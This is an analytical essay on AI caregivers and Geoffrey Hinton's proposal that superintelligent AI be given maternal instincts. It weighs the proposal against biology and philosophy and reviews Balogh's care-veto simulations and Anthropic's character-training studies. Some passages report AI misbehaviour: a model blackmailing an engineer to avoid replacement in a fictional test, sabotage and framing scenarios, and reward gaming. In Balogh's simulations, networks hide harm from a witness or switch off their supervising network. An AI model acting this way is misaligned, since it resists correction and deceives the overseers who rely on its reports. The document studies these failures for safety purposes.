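Any assistant can cater to people or overprotect them, and the best evidence for both comes from general chatbots. Enfeeblement is a risk with any assistant too, but an AI caregiver increases it by acting before anyone asks. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter has already decided that the letter needs writing, a decision an AI caregiver could make for them.

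The other failures depend more on the relationship. Ordinary software can be hard to give up, but a companion can also plead with a user who tries to leave. A general assistant can reduce a person's contact with others by being useful, while a companion can also compete with those people for the person's affection. One person may pay for a caregiver and instruct it while another depends on it, which creates a conflict of interest from the start. A system can get used to someone's distress only after knowing them for a long time.

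Caregiver designs also make the failures more dangerous in combination, because one failure can keep away the person who would have noticed another. If Ruth's daughter visits less because the assistant reports that all is well, she is less likely to see her mother holding on to the furniture as she crosses the room. The assistant may miss the problem too if Ruth has told it that she is unsteady only because of the heat.

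## The proposal that AI should relate to people as a mother to a child

Geoffrey Hinton's proposal concerns AI systems so capable that nobody could switch them off or replace them, unlike Ruth's assistant, which her daughter could replace if its advice got worse. He argues that people would be safe only if such systems cared about them, and his model for this is a mother's care for her baby.

### From Las Vegas to Vienna

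Hinton proposed this on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton said companies were wrong to count on keeping AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any such control. They might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He wanted developers to build in "maternal instincts" instead, so that AI would still care about people after overtaking them. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He didn't know how to do this technically, but thought it critical that researchers work on it.

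Hinton has since repeated and extended the proposal. Boran quotes him contrasting a mother with an assistant, whom you can fire, whereas "you can't fire your mother". Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes a blunter summary: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, records an exchange at a public event in Toronto in November 2025, when somebody asked Hinton whether work on the idea had begun. He replied, "Not really," and added, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself."

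A month later he told an interviewer that he had held this view for only a few months. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao (2025) reports him as saying that the care would be unconditional, as a mother wants the best for her child whatever the child's abilities. He thought technology leaders would probably resist the idea because they assume that humans must stay in charge. He also said that only other AI mothers could restrain an "AI mother" that went rogue.

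By October 2026, Hinton sounded less sure that AI mothers would keep caring for people. At Ai4 he had said that "most of them won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct". At Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, he asked whether developers could make an AI protective in a way that would last even if it could modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

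Three days after that talk, on 23 October, Hinton gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture, "Is AI like us and will it like us?" According to the abstract, in TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), the lecture would offer a way of "reframing the problem" of coexistence with superintelligent AI. Balogh reports that the new framing was the relation of mother to child. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026) focuses on his remarks about training. He wanted developers to put as much effort into making AI kind as into making it clever. He said companies now train models on everything and then use human feedback to suppress the bad tendencies, which he compared to painting over a rusty car. He would first teach a model what good behaviour is, and show it bad behaviour only once it could recognise it as bad.

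### The argument in steps

Hinton has made his case in talks and interviews, so the steps need assembling:

1. AI systems will become much more intelligent than people.
2. Whatever other goals they have, intelligent agents will try to stay alive and to get more control.
3. People can't keep control of such agents by dominating them.
4. In the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controls its mother, and she lets it because she cares about it.
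5. Developers should therefore give AI something like maternal instincts.
6. An AI with these instincts wouldn't want to remove them, because it would foresee the harm to the people it cared about.

The second step doesn't require a machine to fear death. An agent that has to keep Ruth's bills paid will fail if somebody deletes it, and more access to her accounts will make the job easier. The same is true of almost any goal. Egan cites a model that, in a test with a fictional scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, using an affair it had learned about from an email. The test is evidence that models can behave this way, though not that every capable agent will.

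Maternal instincts wouldn't remove the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control. A mother also has reason to stay alive for her children's sake, and she controls nearly everything about their lives. If Hinton's proposal worked, very capable AI might still resist being switched off and gather power, but it would use that power for people's benefit. The outcome would then depend on whether it had a good idea of what benefits them.

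For the third step, Hinton relies on the size of the gap in intelligence. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that in November 2026 Hinton compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The Austrian science writer Florian Aigner, who met Hinton in Vienna, thinks we should ask whether an AI is cleverer than humanity, not whether it is cleverer than one person. In *Menschenfreundliche AI braucht menschenfreundliche Menschen* (Aigner, 2026), he points out that no single person understands all of physics, but humanity does, through books, instruments and institutions. This threshold is higher, and AI may take longer to reach it, but Hinton's worry remains because AI systems can also read the books and work in large teams.

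The fourth step, as Hinton first put it, is too strong. A minister who knows no physics can close a nuclear laboratory, and a patient can dismiss a brilliant surgeon. Hinton could answer that these people are all about equally intelligent, and that courts and police back the minister. But some parasites change the behaviour of animals with far larger brains, and they do so without relying on the animals' affection. By November 2026 Hinton was saying only that there are "not many examples in nature". This claim is easier to defend, but it makes the conclusion less urgent, since a shortage of natural examples doesn't show that people couldn't design another arrangement.

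### How a baby moves its mother

A newborn is helpless, but it can get an exhausted adult out of bed several times a night, largely by crying. Zhao reports Hinton's remark that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby's cry, and that hormones reward her for nurturing. When a baby sucks, for instance, the mother's body releases oxytocin, which makes the milk flow and may also strengthen the bond. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks also prompt adults to look after whoever has them, and that this is why people find puppies appealing too.

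All of these signals work only if the adult is already disposed to respond to them. Natural selection produced this disposition over a very long time, because infants whose mothers ignored them tended to die without passing on that indifference. The baby didn't create this disposition and couldn't repair it if it failed. People facing a superintelligent AI, unlike a baby, would have to build the mother first. Once it was running, their appeals would influence it only as far as its builders had succeeded in making it responsive.

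A carer that responds to signals can be exploited, as reed warblers are by cuckoos. A cuckoo chick hatches in a warbler's nest, throws out the warbler's eggs and begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood. The warblers feed it until it is several times their size. As in Hinton's fourth step, a less capable creature controls more capable ones, but the warblers lose their own brood as a result. An AI that responded to signs of human distress could have a similar weakness. For example, Martin could sway Ruth's assistant by telling it that he was in hospital and frightened.

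Wanting a noise to stop is different from caring about whoever is making it. A night nurse can want a patient's bell to stop ringing without caring about the patient, and persistent crying even drives a small number of adults to shake a baby. Hinton recognises this difference. Zhao reports that he thinks the most important thing about a mother is that she genuinely cares. Crying and hormones therefore explain only part of what his proposal needs. Making AI respond to signs of displeasure is not enough, since sycophantic chatbots already do that.

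### Where a mother and her child disagree

In *Parent–Offspring Conflict* (1974), the biologist Robert Trivers explained why even a devoted mother and her child don't want quite the same thing. A mother passes on half her genes to each child, so, all else being equal, natural selection favours mothers who value each child the same. A child shares, on average, only half its genes with a full sibling, so selection favours children who act as if their own welfare counted twice as much as a full sibling's.

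Suppose a toddler is still breastfeeding when a new baby arrives. Each extra feed helps the toddler less than the one before and deprives the baby of 4 units of benefit. The mother weighs both children's benefits equally, while the toddler gives the baby's loss half the weight of its own gain.

| Extra feed | Benefit to toddler | Cost to baby | Net value to mother | Net value to toddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
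| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 |

The mother does best to stop after three feeds, and the toddler does best with four. They agree that there should be no fifth, because it would harm the baby so much that even the toddler would lose by it. In general, they disagree whenever a feed harms the baby more than it helps the toddler, but less than twice as much. This arithmetic describes which behaviour tends to spread over many generations, not how toddlers reason.

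Trivers used the theory to explain the tantrums that accompany weaning in many mammals. A young animal can't force its mother to feed it, so it gains by exaggerating its need, and she gains by discounting some of what she hears. The biologist David Haig later extended the argument to pregnancy. The placenta releases hormones that tend to raise the mother's blood sugar, which benefits the foetus, and her body responds by making more insulin.

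Trivers's theory raises two problems for Hinton's proposal. First, an AI that mothered everyone would have billions of children and would have to ration its help among them, so what it gave Ruth might be fair but not what she asked for. Most users would also have reason to overstate their needs. The second, more basic problem is that people and machines share no genes, and in Trivers's account shared genes explain why mothers restrain themselves at all.

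Care does spread beyond the relatives it evolved for, however. People adopt children, and dogs have nursed kittens. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) traces morality to the bond between mother and offspring, which it says gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. How well a being treats non-relatives it cares about is less certain. People who dote on a puppy may eat pork from factory farms, and a superintelligent AI whose care had spread to humans by accident might be as selective.

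### Real mothers and their helpers

In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that a human mother's commitment to her baby depends on circumstances such as her health, her food supply, the baby's chances of survival and the help she can expect, rather than being automatic. Her evidence includes the foundling homes of early modern Europe, where poor parents left huge numbers of babies, most of whom died. Many of the mothers had no one to help them and could not keep both the baby and their work.

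In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Dupré makes the related point against Hinton that women's experiences after birth vary a great deal. Many don't feel an immediate connection with their babies, and the bond often develops over time. Pregnancy and parenthood alter the brain, but not every woman has a maternal instinct that switches on when she gives birth.

Hrdy's *Mothers and Others* (2009) adds that human mothers didn't evolve to raise children alone. Raising a child to adulthood takes some 13 million calories, more than a foraging mother could supply, so fathers, grandmothers, aunts and older children had to help. A chimpanzee mother rarely lets anyone else hold her newborn, while mothers in many foraging societies pass theirs around. Hrdy thinks shared care made human babies unusually good at reading and charming adults, because they had to win care from people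 who might not give it.

These findings don't fit the unconditional care that Hinton described to Zhao. He could reply that engineers needn't copy real mothers and could aim for the devotion of a very good mother at her best. That is a reasonable aim, but real mothers then provide less of a precedent for it, because their devotion depends on certain conditions, including help from other people. Hinton mentioned at Ai4 that mothers feel social pressure to look after their babies as well as instinct. A superintelligent AI would feel such pressure, if at all, mainly from other AI systems, which is presumably why he wants other AI mothers to restrain a rogue one. But several copies of the same model would be a poor substitute for a mother's relatives, because they would probably share the same fault.

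Real mothers still support an important part of Hinton's case. A mother could overpower her baby and would often sleep better if she ignored it, yet most mothers feed it instead. This shows that care can keep a more capable being from neglecting or harming a weaker one. Anyone who thinks that greater intelligence must lead to exploitation has to account for this. It doesn't follow that babies are in control, that a machine could be built with the same restraint, or that such a machine would serve adults well.

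### What a baby controls

A baby has some control over when its mother wakes, feeds it and picks it up. In Emerson's terms, it has power over her, since it can overcome her wish to stay asleep. But it has no say in where the family lives, who else looks after it or whether it has a vaccination, and it can't hold her to account or leave. "Control" in Hinton's fourth step therefore means that the baby's needs influence what the mother does. When people talk about keeping control of AI, they usually mean being able to set its goals, check its work and stop it, none of which a baby can do to its mother.

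The difference matters most when carer and dependent disagree. Unlike a hungry baby, Ruth has a considered opinion about Martin that a carer could override, and she has rights over her savings. An AI mother might protect the money, find her better company and be right about both, but leave her no way to refuse. Hinton counts it as an advantage that nobody can fire a mother, but to a republican this sounds like the kindly master.

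Children also put up with their parents' power because it ends. Good parents give it up in stages, and by adulthood the child can move away and ignore their advice. In Hinton's picture, people would stay babies while the mother grew more capable every year. Kant thought a government that treated its subjects as children, unable to judge what was good for them, would be the greatest despotism imaginable, even if it meant well. Many adults would probably think the same of a machine that ruled them this way.

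Kittay's daughter Sesha is a reason to be cautious about objecting to permanent dependence, since it can be part of a good life. But Sesha's dependence is inevitable, whereas people would largely create humanity's dependence on an AI mother by deciding to build one. They would owe one another a better justification than its kindness. Hinton's justification is that the alternative is replacement, which depends on whether he has left out other options.

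### Objections and alternatives

Critics most often object to the word "maternal". Boran calls the metaphor sexist, though perhaps not in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. Dupré quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who has written that over decades, men selling an image of motherhood constructed the idea of a ready-made maternal instinct. The phrase "traditional femininity", which critics often repeat, comes from Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, not from any quoted remark of Hinton's.

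The objection is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but it doesn't affect most of the argument. Hinton could say "parental" throughout without weakening his case, especially since fathers and grandmothers also get up for crying babies. EconoTimes' account of his Tenerife talk refers to a parent and a dependent child, though the wording may be the reporter's. Dropping the word "instinct" would weaken his case more, because he needs a disposition strong enough to persist even when the system could be better off without it.

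Boran's other objection is about power, since a few privileged people at a few companies build AI. She would rather have governance and accountability than a machine that acts like a selfless carer. The analogy leaves out that an AI mother would, at least at first, have a provider with aims of its own, whereas a baby's mother works for nobody. Hinton shares some of this concern, and told Rogelberg that short-term profits drive the companies' research.

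Hinton wants regulation as well as care. In Vienna he called for an authority that could keep dangerous chatbots off the market, as regulators do with medicines. He also suggested an international network of AI safety institutes, through which countries could share methods of making AI benevolent without revealing how their most intelligent systems work. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that he joined 400 scientists the same month in calling for a global body to contain AI. Boran and Hinton therefore agree on more than her article suggests, though they disagree about whether rules would be enough once AI could get around them.

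Other researchers offered alternatives within days of the Ai4 talk. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and old friend of Hinton's, told the same conference that his was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency, and said that nobody should ever have to give up their dignity. Her objection, reported by Egan, fits the worry about adults in the position of babies. But it is about what people should keep, so it doesn't address Hinton's claim, in his third step, about what they will be able to keep. If he is right, Li needs a way to protect human agency from systems that no longer obey.

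Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive and now runs the alignment company Softmax, suggested building collaborative relationships between people and AI instead of instilling human values in AI. Collaboration would suit adults better than being treated like infants. But it works best when each side has something the other needs, and under asymmetric dependence the AI might need very little from people.

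Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own plan. LeCun wants AI that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails that he compares to animal instincts. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. Hinton thinks submission will fail and care has to replace it, while LeCun would build in both. LeCun's version would keep people in charge for longer if it worked, but the two guardrails could conflict. If Ruth orders the assistant to pay Martin, obeying her means making the payment, while empathy is a reason not to, so the designers would have to decide which guardrail takes priority.

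Other proposals reverse the roles and make people the parents. Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and must learn from somebody that other people's troubles matter. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes that people keep close control of AI when it is new and loosen it as the system matures, as parents do. It cites Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, who compares today's narrow systems to small children, human-level AI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult.

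Comparing AI to a grown child who cares for an ageing parent at least gets the order right, since people make AI and train it before it can overtake them. The relationship also suits adults better than that of an infant to its mother. Ruth brought up her daughter, who is now stronger than she is and understands the bank's app. Ruth depends on her more every year, but she still owns the house and can tell her daughter to mind her own business. Natural selection supports this kind of care much less than a mother's, because helping a parent of 78 adds little to the number of one's descendants. It depends mostly on upbringing, affection and custom, which sometimes fail to secure it.

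## Whether a disposition to care can be built and kept

An AI system would have to acquire a disposition to care through training, its equivalent of upbringing. That disposition would then have to last through new situations, further training and growing rewards for doing something else.

### What three training methods take helping to be

Christian compares methods of training AI by the relationship each sets up between person and machine. In the oldest method, a developer writes a formula that awards points, and the system learns by trial and error to maximize its points. The developer is like a manager who sets bonuses, and the system may find a way to earn the bonus without doing the job. In the 1990s, two graduate students gave a football-playing program they had built a small reward for taking possession of the ball. It learned to vibrate beside the ball and take possession many times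 a second. Children can exploit rewards too. When the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, she soon began force-feeding him water to earn more.

An assistant that earned a point for each tablet Ruth marked as taken might pester her until she pressed the button to silence it. Parents use rewards too, but Christian points out that they use them as a short-term tactic to serve broader aims. Gans could see that his scheme had gone wrong because he cared about both children, whereas a system that has only the reward formula has nothing to check it against.

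Around 2000, researchers began to build AI systems that infer a person's goal from their behaviour and then pursue it. A Stanford team used this method to teach a model helicopter to perform stunts from expert pilots' demonstrations. Christian likens the relationship to that of teacher and apprentice, but it is closer to care, because the more capable party takes on the less capable party's goals. Toddlers of 18 months also take on another person's goal when they open a door for an adult whose hands are full.

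But the method depends on what people can demonstrate, and Ruth can't demonstrate a safe way out of the bath if she no longer has one. It also doesn't cover help that nobody asks for, and it gives the system no basis for refusing to help a gambler gamble or Ruth pay Martin.

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose the better of two video clips a few hundred times. The researchers could neither write a formula for a backflip nor demonstrate one, but the robot learned to do it within about an hour. Companies train today's chatbots with the same kind of comparison, using answers instead of clips. Christian describes the result as the response that a focus group would most approve of. This training leaves out the particular person, since the raters have never met Ruth. It also treats approval as if it were welfare, which is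 one source of sycophancy.

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposed training models to be kind, which he defines as being motivated to maximise someone else's reward. During training, a model would write a reply, predict the user's response, swap the names to put itself in the user's place, and learn from the reward it would have received there. Hewson admits that this assumes people want what the model wants. A system that cannot break a hip would be a poor judge of Ruth's fear of the dark landing. The method also accounts only for the person in the conversation, so a model trained this way could please Ruth's daughter at Ruth's expense.

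### A learner that ignores the recipient

Balogh tried to build a disposition to care from scratch, in a simulated world small enough to check completely. A few people become thirsty and ask for water, and a neural network has two steps to serve each request. It can give water, swap the water (which is sometimes poisoned), or work on a task of its own for a reward. A faster version of the task gives a larger reward but uses up all the remaining time. Balogh calls a missed deadline a lapse.

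Balogh first proves that some learners can't acquire care. Suppose a network learns only from its own reward, and neither that reward nor anything it observes depends on which outcomes count as harm. The network will then learn exactly the same behaviour in two worlds that differ only in their harm labels, such as one where poisoning someone counts as harm and one where it counts as relief. This is because each step of learning depends on the reward and the network's current settings, and the labels appear in neither. When Balogh reversed all the labels in his simulation, the network's behaviour stayed identical, bit for bit.

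Care therefore has to come from outside such an objective. The learner needs what Balogh calls a witness, a source of information that depends on what happens to the other person. Something must also determine which outcomes are bad.

The theorem is almost obvious once stated, and narrower than it may sound. Language models learn from text full of human concern and from raters who object to cruelty, so their training isn't blind in this way. Balogh himself says the theorem doesn't rule out care arising from richer training. But it describes one commercial temptation well. If a provider trained a companion only to increase minutes of use, and the companion saw no sign of how Daniel was faring, it would learn the same behaviour whether those minutes helped or harmed him.

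### How Balogh's construction works

The construction has four parts:

1. *A fixed vocabulary of harm.* People write it before training begins, and the network can't change it. It gives a grade of 1 when a thirsty person gets clean water or nothing bad happens, 0.2 for a lapse and 0 for poisoning. It grades what happens to the person, not a report of what happened.
2. *A learned measure of acceptability, g.* The network learns a value between 0 and 1 for each action in each situation. The value depends on the worst harm that could follow if the network took that action now and then made the best choices available.
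3. *Separation from the network's own reward.* The part of the network that ranks actions by reward goes on learning from reward, but nothing it learns can alter g.
4. *A veto.* The network may carry out only actions for which g is at least 0.5. If no action reaches 0.5, it must take one with the highest g. Among the permitted actions, it picks whichever it values most for its own purposes.

The measure has to look ahead because an act that harms nobody now can remove the chance to help later. Suppose someone is waiting, two steps remain and the water is poisoned. If the network works on its own task, nobody suffers yet, so the immediate grade is 1. But only one step is then left, and swapping the water and delivering it takes two, so g is only 0.2. Handing over the poisoned water has a g of 0. Swapping it has a g of 1 and is the only action the veto allows. Ruth's assistant would need to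 look ahead in a similar way. Putting off her prescription on a Friday afternoon harms nobody that day, but the pharmacy may be shut until Monday.

The network learns g from a second network, which Balogh calls the mother. If the learner proposes something harmful, its turn ends without reward and the mother network performs the right action instead, so the thirsty person still gets water. Correction alone doesn't teach the learner to help. If it keeps the reward for its own task and also gets credit for the mother network's help, it gets the most reward by leaving the helping to the mother network. Once the learner's judgements are accurate enough, Balogh removes the mother network.

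### Multiplier, penalty or veto

A designer might hope for something gentler than a veto, such as making harmful actions less attractive. A simplified example that ignores everything after the present step shows the difficulty. A system can either help someone, which has a value of 3 to the system and a g of 1, or continue its own task, which has a value of r and a g of 0.2.

- *Multiplier:* the system multiplies each value by g. Helping scores 3 × 1 = 3, and the task scores 0.2r. The task wins once r exceeds 15.
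- *Penalty:* the system subtracts 10(1 − g) from each value. Helping still scores 3, and the task scores r − 8. The task wins once r exceeds 11.
- *Veto:* the system discards any action with a g below 0.5 if a better one is available. The task never wins, whatever r is.

| Value of the task, r | Task's score with multiplier | Task's score with penalty | What the system does under the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
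| 5 | 1 (it helps) | −3 (it helps) | Helps |
| 12 | 2.4 (it helps) | 4 (it does the task) | Helps |
| 20 | 4 (it does the task) | 12 (it does the task) | Helps |
| 1,000 | 200 (it does the task) | 992 (it does the task) | Helps |

A bigger penalty only raises the reward needed to outweigh it. With a penalty of 100(1 − g), the system chooses the task once r exceeds 83. Balogh proves that a penalty can work as well as a veto if the designers know how large the system's rewards could become and set the penalty high enough. The penalty fails when rewards have no known limit.

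Multipliers do somewhat better in Balogh's full world than in this example, because a network that stops to help can earn its usual reward later. A strong enough multiplier then keeps working however much the task's regular reward rises, but a single large reward can still outweigh it. The task normally gives a reward of 1 per step, and the single reward must exceed 36 to outweigh a multiplier of 0.5, or 3,391 to outweigh a multiplier of 0.01.

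A veto works, but so does any other rule that ranks every permitted action above every forbidden one, however much the system values the forbidden ones. We make a similar distinction between people. A night nurse who would abandon a patient in danger for $50,000, though not for $50, values her patients highly but hasn't ruled out abandoning them.

The drawback of absolute priority is that a veto can't weigh a slight harm against a great benefit. The result therefore depends on what the vocabulary counts as harm and how severe it rates each harm. If it counted the loss of Ruth's savings as harm but not the loss of her say over them, the veto would block her payment to Martin whatever she said. People have to write the vocabulary, so the dispute about paternalism arises again when they decide what counts as harm. Balogh's method can enforce the standard they choose but can't show that it is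 right.

### What the simulations found

In one test, Balogh removed the mother network after 16 updates and put the learner in a larger world with unfamiliar people. He then raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60 as it kept learning. In all five runs, the veto blocked every action it should have, and harm stayed at the lowest level possible in that world.

In a harder test, Balogh let further training change the network's internal representation, the patterns it uses to tell situations apart. He added a second world in which the network drafts a reply privately, then speaks it or replaces it, and in which one word hurts the listener. He trained three networks to represent the harmful word and a harmless one more alike. After each proposed update, a program checked whether the network could still make every required judgement with a safety margin. If it couldn't, the program tried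 a smaller update or rejected the change. In one run it rejected 72 of 120 updates completely.

The three protected networks then acted on their own in 486 episodes. They completed all 270 speech episodes without saying the harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in any episode. In 54 of the water episodes, a lapse was already unavoidable when the episode began. Without the protection, the same training left two of the networks unable to act in some situations, and the third would have allowed harmful speech.

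The networks scored perfectly, but Balogh had given them correct judgements before the test for every kind of situation they would meet, and an exact calculation made the same choices. The result is evidence that such judgements can survive in a network that keeps learning, not that the network worked out for itself how to care. Care also reduced reward, with the protected networks averaging about 23 per episode compared with 69 for a system with no restrictions. If that reward were a provider's income, the provider would be giving up two-thirds of it.

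An earlier test did not meet the criteria Balogh had fixed in advance. He later judged two of them badly designed, since one required less harm than was achievable in that world. On his revised reading, four of the five runs caused no avoidable harm, but the fifth kept letting requests lapse. The measure covered only immediate consequences, so this failure supports the case for looking ahead.

Two further experiments address how people could tell whether a system still cares. In one, Balogh gave networks a new action that hid harm from the witness. A network whose measure learned from reports came to hide harm on nearly every step, and it caused over twenty times the unavoidable level of harm while the reported harm was zero. A network whose measure depended on people's actual condition treated hiding as a lapse whenever someone was waiting. In Ruth's case, the first network is like an assistant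 that learns from tablets marked as taken, and the second is like one that learns from whether she is well. Balogh concedes that even the second design would fail if the system could fake the person's relief.

In the other experiment, he mixed the correct grades with a voice that always said everything was fine. If the voice has a share *f* of the training signal, the grade for a lapse drifts towards 0.2(1 − *f*) + *f*, which reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when *f* is 0.375. At shares of 0.4 and above, the veto stopped blocking lapses within 27 updates. But the networks only began to cause noticeable harm 129 to 535 updates later, once they had learned to do things the veto would have blocked. A system can therefore keep behaving well for some time after losing the safeguard.

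### What the guarantees assume

Balogh's guarantees hold only in worlds he has fully described. He gave the network 27 roles, or kinds of situation and action, and correct information about what each action leads to. An earlier network that learned people by name failed between a quarter and a third of the time when someone new asked for water. The roles solved that problem, and the same 27 values then worked for 128 people. But when Balogh let two people ask at once or made the water run out, those values allowed harmful actions, because no role covered those cases.

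Ruth's life has no predefined list of roles, so when she says she is "a bit wobbly, but it's only the heat", a system has to recognise a possible need before it can apply any measure of acceptability to it. Balogh leaves open whether a large language model forms the kind of description his theorem requires.

The guarantees also assume that nobody tampers with the veto or the checks on updates. Ruth's provider would have the power to remove them, but the water world includes no such company. A protected measure also stays the same whether it is right or wrong. Balogh found that his most strictly certified version would preserve a mistaken set of grades just as well as a correct one.

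He also doesn't prove that the system would choose to keep the mechanism, as Hinton expects a caring AI to do. A related simulation suggests it might not. Balogh let the learner switch off the mother network during the learner's upbringing, after which nothing would interrupt the learner's reward. Switching it off became worthwhile when the reward for helping was less than about 82 percent of the reward for the learner's own task. The construction protects the people who need water but not the supervisor. Balogh also raised the learner's rewards without making it more capable than its teacher, so the simulations don't test the situation that worries Hinton most.

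### Whether trained character carries over

Developers shape a large language model's character through training rather than giving it a separate, protected measure of care. They then test whether that character appears in situations the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test.

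The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios much like the tests, which also covered sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with a larger set of such examples, to about 1 percent.

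The researchers got the same improvement from a set of conversations one twenty-eighth of that size, in which the AI faced no dilemma itself and only advised users who did. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories resembled the test.

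This is good evidence that character can carry over, because the training was so unlike the tests. It also suggests that a system might learn to treat Ruth well without its developers foreseeing every situation. However, the tests were fictional and the models are now old. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This could be a problem for companion apps that let users choose the name, as Daniel did, because a character that a company trained under one name might be weaker under another.

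Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that worked after others had failed, but warn that training on cases like the test can improve the test score without improving conduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

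Lindsey's judgement is the safer guide to what a typical attempt would achieve, because it covers a company's broader experience, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report selected successes. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes it harder to tell whether a model has acquired a disposition to care or has learned how to behave in tests.

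### Whether it survives later training

Character that carries over to new situations may still not last through further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and examples persisted and even grew when they trained a smaller Claude model further. But that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents and examples had also encouraged. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

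Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a trained character survives later training against it. They taught a small open model a short constitution, which included rules against causing harm and gaming tests, and then rewarded it for breaking those rules. The model learned to break them, though the earlier training slowed one kind of rule-breaking at first. Some of the character survived, since the model remained less inclined to lie than one without the character training.

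Giving the model reasons for its rules made little difference, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that reasons help. But the reasons were weak. One version of the constitution said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and another derived them from American interests. The studies also tested different things, since reasons might help a model apply a rule in a new situation without helping it resist a reward for breaking the rule. Khursheed and colleagues cite other research on both sides, including a study in which a small amount of conflicting training erased the effects of earlier alignment training.

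The model with character training was also more likely to argue that its rules didn't cover what it was about to do. A caregiver could fail in the same way. If a provider rewarded Ruth's assistant for sales, the assistant might keep talking about her welfare and conclude that she needed a more expensive tablet organiser.

Balogh's construction blocks this route by keeping the system's own reward away from g. He leaves open how to do that in a large model, where the same internal connections serve many purposes. Keeping unkind material out of later training might not be enough. Balogh cites experiments in which one model picked up another's traits by training on its outputs, even when the outputs were only strings of numbers, though this happened mainly between models with the same origin. Ruth's provider might therefore retrain her assistant on grocery orders written by another model and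 unintentionally change how it responds when she is ill.

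## What could keep an unequal care relationship safe

Because training can't guarantee that an assistant will keep treating Ruth well, part of her safety has to come from outside the assistant, such as from a contract, a second carer or an inspector. Most of the proposals resemble safeguards in hospitals, trusts and care homes, which have long had to limit what a stronger party can do to someone who relies on it. An AI product may resemble several of these institutions at once, so its designers have to decide which institution's rules it should follow.

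### Two accounts of which norms apply

Suppose a lonely person tells a chatbot that they have nobody to talk to, and it changes the subject. In a maths tutor this could be a sensible limit, but in a mental health app it would be a fault. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, use this example to argue that what an AI system should do depends on the role it fills. They describe roles by four functions:

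- *Care* is meeting someone's needs without expecting repayment.
- *Transaction* is keeping a fair account of what each side gives.
- *Hierarchy* is one party directing the other.
- *Mating* covers sex and romance.

People expect a different mix of care, repayment and authority in each kind of relationship. In research that Reinecke and Earp describe, Americans expected siblings to care for each other a great deal, keep little track of favours and give each other few orders. These expectations also predicted moral judgements. People thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order at work than elsewhere, and worse to ignore a friend's feelings than a colleague's.

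Manzini and colleagues name four values that almost any relationship should respect: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. These values set only a minimum, so a relationship with an assistant is acceptable if it violates none of them. Benefit and flourishing differ mainly in timescale. A companion that always agrees with a user may cheer them up tonight, but over a year they may lose the habit of dealing with people who disagree.

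The role-based account guides designers in more detail, but it relies on expectations that people formed for one another. Reinecke and colleagues found that people wanted humans to keep equal or greater authority in nearly every relationship with an AI, even when the AI was teaching the human. The value-based account still applies when a conversation moves from a gas bill to grief, but it is too general to settle whether the assistant should ring Ruth's daughter.

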